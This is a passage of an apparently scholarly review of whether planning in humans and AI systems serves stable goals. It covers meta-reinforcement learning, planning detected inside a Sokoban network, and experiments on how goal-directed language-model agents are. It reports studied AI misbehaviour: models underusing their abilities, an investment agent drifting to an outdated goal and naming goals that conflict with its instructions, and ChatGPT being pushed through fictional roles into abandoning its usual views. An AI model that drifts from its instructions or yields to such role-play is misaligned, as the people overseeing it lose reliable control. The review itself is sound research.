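People spend years planning for things very different from salt and sugar water, such as a just society or a good name. One account from 2023 holds that human values like these are mostly concepts people learn through language. Its proponent, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, calls it speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. On this account, a child hears people talk about honesty, loyalty and cruelty, and her brain learns to predict such talk in roughly the way a language model learns to predict text. At that stage, the concepts are only part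 of her understanding of the world.

Reward then connects them to what she does. Her parents praise her for telling the truth. Words such as "right" and "good" already have pleasant associations, and some of these spread to anything she often hears mentioned with those words. She also copies the people around her. As an adult, she can plan by using her model of the world to predict what an honest person would do.

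The proponent thinks these concepts get their influence from comfort. Hunger and thirst produce strong rewards, but someone with a full fridge and a secure home gets few signals that strong. She still has to decide what to do with her life, and she tends to fall back on her culture's ideas about what she should do. Her goals may therefore vary much more than those of a hungry person, who plans for food.

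This account explains why people often don't know what they want, and why a book can change what they want. It also explains how a voter who likes one of her party's policies can come to like another that she keeps hearing mentioned with it, even if the two have no logical connection. Habits of thought can also outlast the values behind them, as when someone leaves a strict church but keeps judging her neighbours by its rules.

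Critics accept part of this but deny that comfort leaves people without strong drives. Evolution had to make people want to reproduce as well as eat, and one critic argues that this probably produced a drive for social status that stays active even when people are well fed. The proponent agrees that such drives exist but replies that they work through learned concepts. People gain status by living up to whatever those around them admire, so the same drive may lead a monk to fast and a banker to work until midnight. This reply is fair, but it gives some support to the view that planning has a stable objective, since the monk's plans and the banker's would both serve the drive for status.

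The same critic worries that learned concepts may serve purposes other than the learner's own. For example, a compassionate student might adopt a movement's way of thinking about compassion and, within a year, be spending her weekends recruiting for it. Her values now help the movement spread, which she might not have chosen. The proponent accepts that this happens but replies that any outside goal can take hold only through a motive the person already has.

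Byrnes looks for the origin of human values in innate circuits, and the proponent calls this perhaps their strongest disagreement. The rat experiments support Byrnes on food and drink. They provide little evidence about concepts that need language, because experimenters cannot tell a rat that sugar water is good for thirst.

### Planning around one's own habits

Someone who eats biscuits whenever there are any in the house may stop buying them because she can predict that she would open the packet without really deciding to. Standard models of planning leave this out, because they assume that an agent who has found the best action will take it.

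Moran, Keramati and Dolan (2021), in *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities*, illustrate the difference with an agent that has to choose between two places to act. In each place it can go left or right, and its model-free tendency is to go left. In the first place, right earns 1 point and left loses 1. In the second, left earns 1 and right loses 1. A planner that ignores its own tendencies expects to earn 1 point in either place. If *p* is the chance that the old tendency takes over, the places are in fact worth

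first place: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

second place: 1

With *p* = 0.3, the first place is worth only 0.4, so a planner that knows itself chooses the second.

To test whether people do this, Moran and colleagues had players choose between pictures of two people. The player then received the chosen person's favourite animal and vegetable, either of which might bring points. Four people appeared in the game, and each animal was the favourite of two of them. For example, a man in sunglasses and a child might both like sheep. If a player picks the man and the sheep brings points, a planner should value the child more as well, while a model-free learner credits only the man. Over 300 choices, the players showed both tendencies.

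After every ten choices, participants could alter the game. For two people with the same favourite animal, they had to give one person's vegetable a 75 per cent chance of a reward and the other's a 25 per cent chance. A planner who trusted herself would not care which vegetable got the better odds, since she would pick that person from then on. A planner who expected to drift towards the man in sunglasses would do better to give his vegetable the better odds, so that drifting led to a reward more often.

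The players leaned towards the second strategy. They were more likely to repeat a setting if they had since won animal points by picking the person it favoured, and points won through anyone else had a smaller effect. A model that left out players' allowance for their own tendencies fitted the data significantly worse. Players with stronger model-free tendencies made more allowance for them (a correlation of 0.56), and players who made more allowance took longer over the settings (a correlation of 0.50).

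A simpler explanation is that a player who has come to like the man in sunglasses wants to give him the better vegetable, without predicting anything about herself. The slower decisions are only indirect evidence against this explanation.

The task cannot show whether self-control serves one stable objective, because the players wanted points throughout. The woman with the biscuits wants to be healthy and also wants biscuits. If she has one objective but her actions don't always serve it, she will be glad on Tuesday night that the cupboard is empty. If shard theory is right and her wants depend on her surroundings, she left the biscuits in the shop because her other wants were stronger there. At home in front of the television, she may plan a trip to the late-night garage just as carefully. Most people have probably experienced both the relief and the planning.

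### What each view predicts about an AI that begins to plan

| View of human planning | Goals to expect in an AI that begins to plan | Likely response to a situation unlike its training |
|---|---|---|
| It serves one stable objective | One overriding goal | New methods, same goal |
| It serves learned wants | Many goals, each tied to certain contexts | Skilful pursuit of a goal that no longer makes sense |
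| It serves values that reflection can revise | Goals that change as the system reads and reasons | Possibly a new goal, after nothing more than an argument |

The human evidence for a single objective is strongest for bodily needs, which an AI system does not have. A system can learn from its training score without coming to want a high one, as Turner argued about reward, so the score may not play the same role as a bodily need.

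Incentive learning is good evidence that a planner's goals can be tied to the conditions in which it learned them. Suppose a company trains an AI system to plan deliveries during months of mild weather, when faster was always better. When the roads freeze, the system may account for the ice in predicting how long each route will take and still choose the fastest one, because its training never taught it to value speed less when roads are dangerous. The rats corrected this kind of error by eating one meal in their new motivational state. A network with fixed connections has no equivalent of that meal, though someone can write the lesson into its instructions.

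The third prediction is the hardest to check against people. The proponent of the language-based account observes that more intelligent people seem to rely more on explicit reasoning, and that many people wish their instincts influenced them less. If AI systems were similar, reflection would tend to replace their mixture of learned responses with deliberate goals. The critic thinks that many people, including some of the most intelligent, would prefer to be more spontaneous. So even in humans, it is unclear whether reflection favors deliberate goals or spontaneity.

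If goals do change through reflection, a system could acquire new ones after its training has ended, and its behaviour during training would be a poor guide to them. The language-based account also gives some hope, because a system that learns from human writing should pick up the concepts of human values without special effort. It is uncertain whether reward training then ties the system's plans to those concepts. In 2023 the account's proponent reported that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump, although people had probably never rated such songs in its training. The training seemed to have attached approval to a broad idea rather than to particular requests. But users could get the same system to abandon its usual views by giving it an elaborate fictional role.

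## Whether training by reward alone can produce planning

An AI system can't plan toward the goals it has learned unless it has also learned to plan. Rats and people plan after learning from reward, but evolution had already equipped their brains to do so. An artificial network starts with random connections, so someone who accepts the heuristic-policy claim can still expect reward training to produce only habits. Researchers have tested this by training networks on reward and examining what they learned.

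### A fast learner inside a slow one

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so what it computes at one moment depends on what it computed just before. It can therefore store information both in its connections, which change slowly and only during training, and in its activity, which changes from moment to moment and can carry a record of recent events even when the connections stay fixed.

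In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang et al. (2018) propose a theory of how the brain learns. They assume that the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures connected to it form a recurrent network, which receives information about recent actions and rewards. They also assume that dopamine adjusts the connections in this network through reward prediction errors, which is a form of model-free learning. Finally, they assume that the animal meets a long series of different but related tasks. They argue that under these conditions, the slow learning produces a second, much faster learner that works through the network's activity alone, without changing its connections. They call this meta-reinforcement learning.

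In the simplest demonstration, a simulated network chooses between two levers that give rewards with different probabilities. The probabilities change every episode, so the network has to find the better lever each time. After training the network, the researchers froze its connections and gave it new pairs of levers. It tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one. Because its connections could not change, it must have used its activity to keep track of which choices had been rewarded.

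The fast learner can also use strategies that the training rule does not contain. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on eleven levers, with five presses per episode. Nine levers gave 1 point each, and one gave 5 points and changed position every episode. The eleventh gave at most 1 point, but the exact amount showed which lever was worth 5. Pressing the eleventh lever first and then the best one four times earns an average of 20.55 points, compared with 11 for trying the other levers one by one until the best turns up. The trained network pressed the eleventh lever once, which gave a small reward but revealed the best lever, and then went straight to the best one.

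A stored rule would produce the same presses, even though they look like foresight. The informative lever never moved, so the network only had to learn to press it first and then choose the lever it indicated.

The 2018 team then trained eight networks on a version of the two-step spaceship task and froze their connections too. The networks chose as planners do, tending to switch ships after a rare flight led to a win. A simulated planner's reward prediction errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in one network's errors, and a simulated model-free learner's accounted for almost none.

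Wang and colleagues suggest that the brain may acquire planning in the same way, with dopamine training the prefrontal cortex by a model-free method until activity in the cortex implements a model-based one. This would explain why dopamine signals often reflect knowledge of a task's structure, since the predictions that feed into them would come from the trained prefrontal network. If the theory is right, interfering with dopamine's brief signals while an animal first learns such a task should hinder the emergence of planning, and damage to the prefrontal cortex should remove the traces of planning from dopamine signals.

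The most serious objection is that the networks may only have learned to mimic planning, using the kind of stored rule that Akam, Costa and Dayan described. Such a rule would have worked well in the 2016 version of the game because the chance of reaching each planet from each ship never changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. In 2018 they compared how the previous five rounds influenced the networks' choices and rats' choices. The two patterns were similar, and Wang and colleagues argue that the pattern rules out one model-free alternative, though it does not rule out every stored rule. A harder test would change where the ships fly and then check whether a frozen network adjusted.

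The fast learner also depends heavily on the tasks used in training. In the 2016 experiments, networks that had trained on pairs of levers where one was good exactly when the other was bad did worse on pairs that paid out independently. Training also does not always succeed. In 2018, only 14 of 50 networks reached the best possible performance on a task adapted from Harry Harlow's work with monkeys, in which an animal has to learn from a single trial which of two new objects hides food.

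Animal studies support parts of the theory. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied animals on a task in which the better option switches. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the animals' improvement across sessions depended on changing connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on recurrent activity there. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, also link learning to learn with changes in prefrontal activity.

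Another study, *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, reports that switching dopamine neurons on or off just as animals learned the outcome of a round in a two-step task did not change their next choice. Checks in the same animals showed that the technique worked. The result fits the idea that dopamine trains the network slowly while the network's activity guides choices from round to round. It counts against Wang and colleagues' further suggestion that dopamine itself may carry information about recent rewards to the network. The study's explanation is that the animals infer a hidden fact about the task, such as which side is currently rewarded, which need not involve looking ahead.

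The theory gives good reason to think that training by reward can produce a flexible learner, but weaker reason to think that it can produce a planner. The two-step task is too simple to distinguish the two.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a harder test. In this puzzle game, a player must push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by reward alone. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for each step. A move became more likely if the reward that followed was higher than the network had predicted, and less likely if it was lower.

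The network has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It stores its activity in a grid that matches the board's squares. It had no built-in rules of the game or procedure for searching through moves. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen. A design that explicitly simulates future moves solved 84 per cent, and a recurrent network whose memory was not laid out as a grid solved 74 per cent.

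Guez and colleagues wanted a definition of planning that does not depend on how a system works inside, so they looked for three signs of it: that the network copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance on levels with seven. It also solved about 5 per cent more of a harder set of levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before its first move. A recurrent network without a grid gained nothing from the wait, so recurrence alone was not enough to make use of the extra time.

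The variety of levels also mattered. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels performed worse on their training levels than networks trained on many more levels did on theirs. Guez and colleagues suggest this is because a large collection includes easier puzzles, which prepare a network for harder ones. After training on 10,000 levels, the large network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while a smaller network's was 33.5 points lower.

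These tests cannot rule out that the network relies on a large set of heuristics that happen to benefit from more computation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They counted the network as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose its moves.

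The researchers began by guessing how the network might represent a plan. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The answers depend on what the network does later, so they let it play on and recorded what happened.

They then tried to read the answers from the network's activity before it acted. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds them up to give each possible answer a score, then picks the highest:

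score of answer *k* = *w*₁ₖ × *g*₁ + *w*₂ₖ × *g*₂ + … + *w*₃₂ₖ × *g*₃₂

The *g*s are the 32 numbers and the *w*s are weights fitted to recorded games. A probe with five possible answers has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to compute a route itself. The probes predicted future moves far better than similar probes that took the board itself as input. Their combined answers for the whole board usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had a gap.

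A plan that a probe can read from the network's activity might still have no effect on its moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the network normally solved by the short route. While the network played, they altered its activity by adding the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same size.

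| Layer altered | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random alterations varied widely between sets, and altering the first layer's plan for boxes worked only moderately better than altering it at random. The other results are hard to explain unless the network follows the plan that the probes detect.

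Extra time improves the network's plan. When the researchers held the network still for five steps, it ran through its layers 15 more times, and the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. During the first 50 million steps of training, extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the stage when the probes could first decode its plans well.

The network seemed to build its plans from both ends, extending several paths at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. This method, called bidirectional search, can greatly reduce the work of planning. If a route takes ten steps with three options at each, searching from one end means examining up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Searching five steps from each end means examining up to 2 × 3⁵ = 486 and finding a pair that meets. Nobody had built this method into the network, and most planning programs trained by reinforcement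 learning only search forwards.

There is less evidence that the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it drops a blocked route for a longer one, or sends a box to a different target, and they describe these as suggestive. These changes could also come from local rules, such as extending a path to the next free square and erasing it at a dead end. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces planning in another Sokoban network to parts of its memory that hold paths and to small filters that extend them. If planning consists of many simple learned operations, then "bundle of heuristics" and "planner" may both accurately describe the same network.

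Practice seems to change how much the network gains from thinking. In a separate training run reported in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), eight extra thinking steps began to help within 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, possibly because the network had become good enough at medium levels to need less time, just as people need less time for tasks they have practised.

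Training by reward alone can therefore produce planning, which refutes the strongest form of the heuristic-policy claim but not a weaker one. The Sokoban network plans in one small world, with a memory that its designers shaped to fit the board, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They did find signs of planning in another game and in a non-recurrent network.

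Like Leela's move-picking network, the Sokoban network might fail a devaluation test, because it receives no information about what solving a level is worth. Its behavior would be habitual by Dickinson's definition, even though it planned every route.

### When reward favours thinking

The Sokoban network runs the same three rounds of computation before every move, whether or not the move requires them, whereas a person can decide to stop and think. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked when reward training would lead a system to make that decision.

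The analysis starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. It specifies the possible situations and actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward for each action. It also has a discount factor, written γ, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes one step later is worth 0.9 now.

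Hanna and Corrado add thought states, thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step, the agent either acts on the world or takes a thought action. A thought action earns no reward and doesn't change the world, but it may change what the agent does next. For simplicity, they assume that the same thought in the same situation always has the same effect and that some reward is always within reach. They also assume that there are no penalties, because an agent might otherwise think only to delay one.

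An agent that already behaves perfectly would never think. If it thought twice before taking an action worth 1, it would earn 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, when it could have earned 1 by acting at once. Thinking helps only an imperfect agent, and only when the agent already behaves better in some other thought state. In simplified form, the condition is

think if γ × value after the thought > value of the best immediate action

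Suppose the best immediate action is worth 0.5, and a thought would lead the agent to behave in a way worth 0.8. If each thought discounts later reward by a factor of 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so reward training favours the thought. If a second thought would raise the value of acting to 0.85, that thought is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, less than the 0.8 from acting now, so the agent should stop after one thought. This resembles the rule that Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray proposed for animals, but here the agent does not calculate anything, because training strengthens the thoughts that increase discounted reward.

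Reward can teach an agent to switch to a better way of acting only if the agent already has one, so the outcome depends on what the agent could do before reward training began. Hanna and Corrado give the example of an agent with two thought states in a corridor of ten squares. In one state it walks away from the goal, and in the other it walks towards it. After one round of improvement, it has learned to change its thought state first and then walk to the goal. After four rounds it stops thinking when it is near the goal, and after ten it never thinks at all. On a task that stays the same, practice eventually removes the thinking, much as long training turns a rat's lever pressing into habit.

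Thinking can also make reward easier to find in the first place. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the goal by its usual behaviour and a 30 per cent chance after a certain thought. If it has that thought one time in ten, the thought gives it a 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent chance, better than 1 per cent. If it has the thought only one time in a hundred, the chance is 0.3 per cent, and the thought does not help.

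Hanna and Corrado then tested whether language models meet the condition. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or with the correct partial sums already in the prompt, which left only the last addition. The models were right between 0 and 7 per cent of the time without the partial sums, and between 29 and 96 per cent of the time with them. Supplying correct steps favours thinking in this comparison. The results show that good intermediate steps would help these models, but not that the models would produce such steps themselves.

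Their other test uses a five-by-five grid. An agent can move or output the letter A, B or C, and the letters have no effect on the grid. In the first stage, the researchers trained a network to imitate another agent that repeatedly picked A or B at random. That agent walked to the bottom right corner after A and to the top left after B. In the second stage, they rewarded the network only for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, a sequence it had never seen completed except by chance.

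The network that could output letters learned much faster than an identical network that could not. Two networks that skipped the first stage learned nothing, because they never found the reward. The network with letters spent about 30 per cent of its steps on them at first and about 15 per cent later, which is roughly two letters per trip. It output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second.

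This is thinking by Hanna and Corrado's definition, but it involves no prediction of consequences. The letters are cues that set off habits, as a shopping list does for someone who knows the shop well. The network that could not output letters used its own movements as cues instead, since moving down two or three times in a row tended to set off the walk to the bottom corner. Reward created something new, because neither habit alone would have completed the task, but it did so by strengthening a useful order for old habits. The social account explains much of human planning in the same way.

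### Planning inside the network and planning in writing

In 2022 Millidge doubted that a network without loops could search within a single pass. Loops do seem to help. After 20 million steps of training in Sokoban, the recurrent network solved 80 per cent of new levels, while a large network without loops solved 14 per cent. But after a billion steps the network without loops had reached 96 per cent, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one of this type. They also cite evidence from 2024 that a chess network looks ahead. A fixed number of computation steps limits how far a network can search, but doesn't prevent it from searching.

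Step-by-step reasoning relaxes this limit, as Millidge expected. The text a language model writes serves the same role as recurrent activity in the Sokoban network, but the number of steps is no longer fixed. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model, R1, mainly by rewarding it for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. According to Bush and colleagues, R1 learned to notice and correct its own mistakes partway through its reasoning. Its earlier training on human text also contributed, and Hanna and Corrado note that the developers rewarded it for putting its reasoning in a marked block before the answer. They theorize that reward strengthened ways of thinking the model could already produce.

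Written plans are easier to inspect than plans inside a network, which matters for oversight. Anyone can read a written plan, but Bush and colleagues could find the Sokoban network's plans only because they guessed what those plans would be about. A readable plan in either form does not necessarily control behaviour, though, and researchers can test whether it does by changing the plan and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. The arithmetic experiment is a crude version of this test, since altering the text before the answer altered the answer. A model may also plan in both ways at once, writing out some steps while it works out others within each pass.

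Something like this difference may exist in people. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two kinds of simulation in brain recordings. In the faster kind, the brain runs through a sequence with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. The slower kind, mentioned earlier, takes about 800 milliseconds per step. Nobody knows yet whether the two do different jobs.

Brains and trained systems share several conditions that seem to favour planning.

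| Condition | Prefrontal cortex, in Wang's theory | Sokoban network | Language model that writes out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied but related tasks | The animal's series of tasks | Up to 900,000 levels | Human writing, then many problems |
| A way to build on earlier steps | Recurrent activity | Recurrent activity in a grid | Its own text |
| Extra computation | More time before a choice | Waiting before the first move | More text before the answer |
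| What exists before reward training | Structure that evolution supplied | Random connections and a grid | Skills learned from human writing |

Variety in tasks affects both whether planning develops and how long it lasts. In the corridor, practice on one task eventually removed thinking, but a system that keeps meeting new tasks has more reason to keep thinking. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking may especially benefit an agent too small to store good behaviour for everything it meets, because it could help the agent reuse the abilities it has kept.

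Extra computation does not replace a good search method, and it can take a lot of time. On the hardest Sokoban levels that Guez and colleagues tried, a larger network solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes. A conventional search program guided by a small network solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours. A developer may choose the network for speed or add the search for reliability.

The Sokoban network is the best evidence that reward alone can produce planning, because it started with random connections and had no examples of planning to copy. Language models are much weaker evidence, because they first learn from text full of plans. But AI companies already want systems that handle varied work, as Carlsmith points out, and they can sell better answers to customers who are willing to wait.

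## How AI agents behave on tests of habit and goal pursuit

A system that can plan may still act from habit most of the time, as people do, so we need experiments to show whether present AI systems plan or act from habit. The most direct experiment would repeat Adams and Dickinson's with a language model in place of the rat.

### A devaluation test that nobody has run

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, describe how to do this, with a focus on compulsion. In a 2011 experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew were worthless more often than healthy people did. One explanation is that the patients have weak goal-directed control because they don't know well enough which response earns which outcome. The rival explanation is that practice has made their habits too strong.

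In the proposed experiment, researchers reward two identical copies of a language-model agent for giving certain responses to certain cues. They train one copy briefly and the other at length. They then make the outcome worthless, either by telling the agents that it no longer has value or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling them. They test both copies without feedback, as Adams and Dickinson tested their rats without food. If the researchers can find the pathway in the network that links a cue directly to a response, they also switch it off and see whether the agent stops giving that response.

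| Explanation of an agent that keeps responding | After which training does it keep responding? | Does it know which response earns what? | With the cue-to-response pathway off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Brief and long alike | Poorly | It keeps responding |
| Strong habit | Long only | Yes | It stops |

Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment, and they report no devaluation result for a language model from anyone else, so there is nothing yet to compare with Adams's results with overtrained rats.

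The design also has to account for the fact that a language model, unlike a rat, has read about habits. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this problem with an anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored as more anxious after reading a story about a trauma and less anxious after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may just have continued the text in the expected way. An agent might likewise keep responding after long training because textbooks describe rats that do. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add another copy of the agent, which reads an account of the training but does not go through it. If this copy behaves like the trained one, practice may not be the cause.

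Switching off a pathway avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged, but it requires a network with separate parts for habit and planning, which current networks rarely have.

How the agent learns about the devaluation also matters. An announcement is in the text the model reads before it answers, so the model may only need to follow it. An unannounced change is closer to what the rats experienced, but a model with fixed connections can learn about it only if the text it reads includes a record of the change.

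Marc-André Schulz ran a related experiment on 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but the rewards depended on the actions for only one of them. In every pair, that copy later learned a new task faster. Dickinson thought that the same link between action and reward keeps animals goal-directed. But the experiment tested how fast the copies learned, not whether they would stop working for something worthless, and it had no copy that only read about the training.

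In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, showed signs of planning on a text version of the two-step task. This is weak evidence, because following a stored rule can look like planning on this task, and GPT-3 may have been trained on published papers that explain how a planner would play.

### How fully models use their abilities

An agent may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

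goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

An agent that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the agent has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose an agent would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it could, but actually averages 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

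Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. For example, they asked a model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of that size.

In another task, the agent knows each block's height and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. In a harder version, the agent has to build the towers while the program replaces one move in five with a random one and sometimes interrupts with a Wikipedia extract. The last task combines measuring, dividing and building.

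The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Several scored full marks for dividing the blocks, but none clearly did so on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that chance could explain the gap. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

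The models ranked similarly across the tasks. The ranking was also mostly the same in a separate test of persistence, in which a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Each model may therefore have a fairly stable tendency to use more or less of its ability, though all the evidence comes from a single blocks-world environment.

This tendency could be a habit. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model may have learned to move on whether or not accuracy matters. It could also be a trade-off between the task and a competing goal, as when an animal saves energy. If so, a model should try harder when the result matters more, as people in the spaceship game planned more for larger prizes. In a rough version of that test by Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when encouraged to "really go for it"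 and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, so its effort depended partly on the stakes. But even the encouraged model performed far below what its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues say that counting measurements cannot distinguish deliberate behaviour from habit. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output, so a long series of measurements could reflect either care or a loop. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length, which kept inventing the program's replies.

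### A key that opens nothing

An agent that uses its abilities fully may still do badly if it misunderstands its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved through mazes one square at a time, given the whole maze as text. It chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring one direction.

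In some mazes the model needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. A player with no preference would take that route about half the time, but the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in an identical maze without the key.

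Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions do not always suppress this association. A cue that prompts an action whether or not the action is useful is close to what psychologists call a habit. The effect was weak, however, since 97 per cent of the model's moves in the maze without a door were still the best available.

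The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The figure was 88 per cent in mazes with few walls and 37 per cent in the most intricate ones. Some of these matches must be luck, since more than one direction often leads towards the goal, but many of the model's mistakes look like sensible moves based on an inaccurate map.

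Altering the Sokoban network's plan usually changed its route. The evidence that the map controls GPT-OSS-20B's moves is weaker, because altering one layer at a time had no effect and researchers had to alter all the layers at once to change the moves.

A second probe predicted the model's next move correctly in 66 per cent of cases using activity from after the model had written out its reasoning, and in 42 per cent using activity from before. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Its best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7 per cent, using activity from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model therefore seems to hold only a rough plan before it reasons, and reasoning seems to shift its activity towards the next step.

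### Staying with a goal that has ended

An agent may also keep pursuing a goal after the reason for it has gone. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions give it a lasting goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund low, and a temporary one, such as making profits until the fund reaches a certain size. Under these instructions, the agent should sell the high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones once the fund reaches that size.

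The researchers measured drift by comparing the tested agent with one that had only the lasting goal. If the comparison agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into clean stocks and the tested agent puts in 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. They scored failure to sell the old stocks separately.

All four models tested drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. Its buying never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of trading, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted most, with substantial drift after only 16 rounds. Failing to sell was generally a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

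To test whether the drift arose because the original instructions were too far back in the text, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with one word fragment, repeated to the same total length. Most of the drift disappeared. In another version, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings. Drift grew with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again. The researchers call this only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

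The more purchases of one kind the transcript contains, the more likely the model is to make another, even though they no longer serve its goal. This resembles habit in the account of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in which repetition alone strengthens an action. Nonsense replies had a similar effect, though they served no goal.

The model's connections do not change during the simulation, so its tendency disappears when a new conversation starts, whereas a rat's habit lasts from one day to the next. In runs where messages had urged the models to keep seeking profit, the researchers asked them at the end which goal they were following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, but GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. This is a second important difference from habit, since someone who turns towards her old address out of habit can still say where she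 lives now. GPT-4o mini may have adopted the temporary goal as its own, in which case its purchases were purposeful, or its answer may have been just another continuation of the transcript.

Arike and colleagues advise against using the simulation to compare later models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already found it too easy.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

A system with a bad habit and a system with a wrong goal should both tend to make the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far language models do. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

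error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average.

| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
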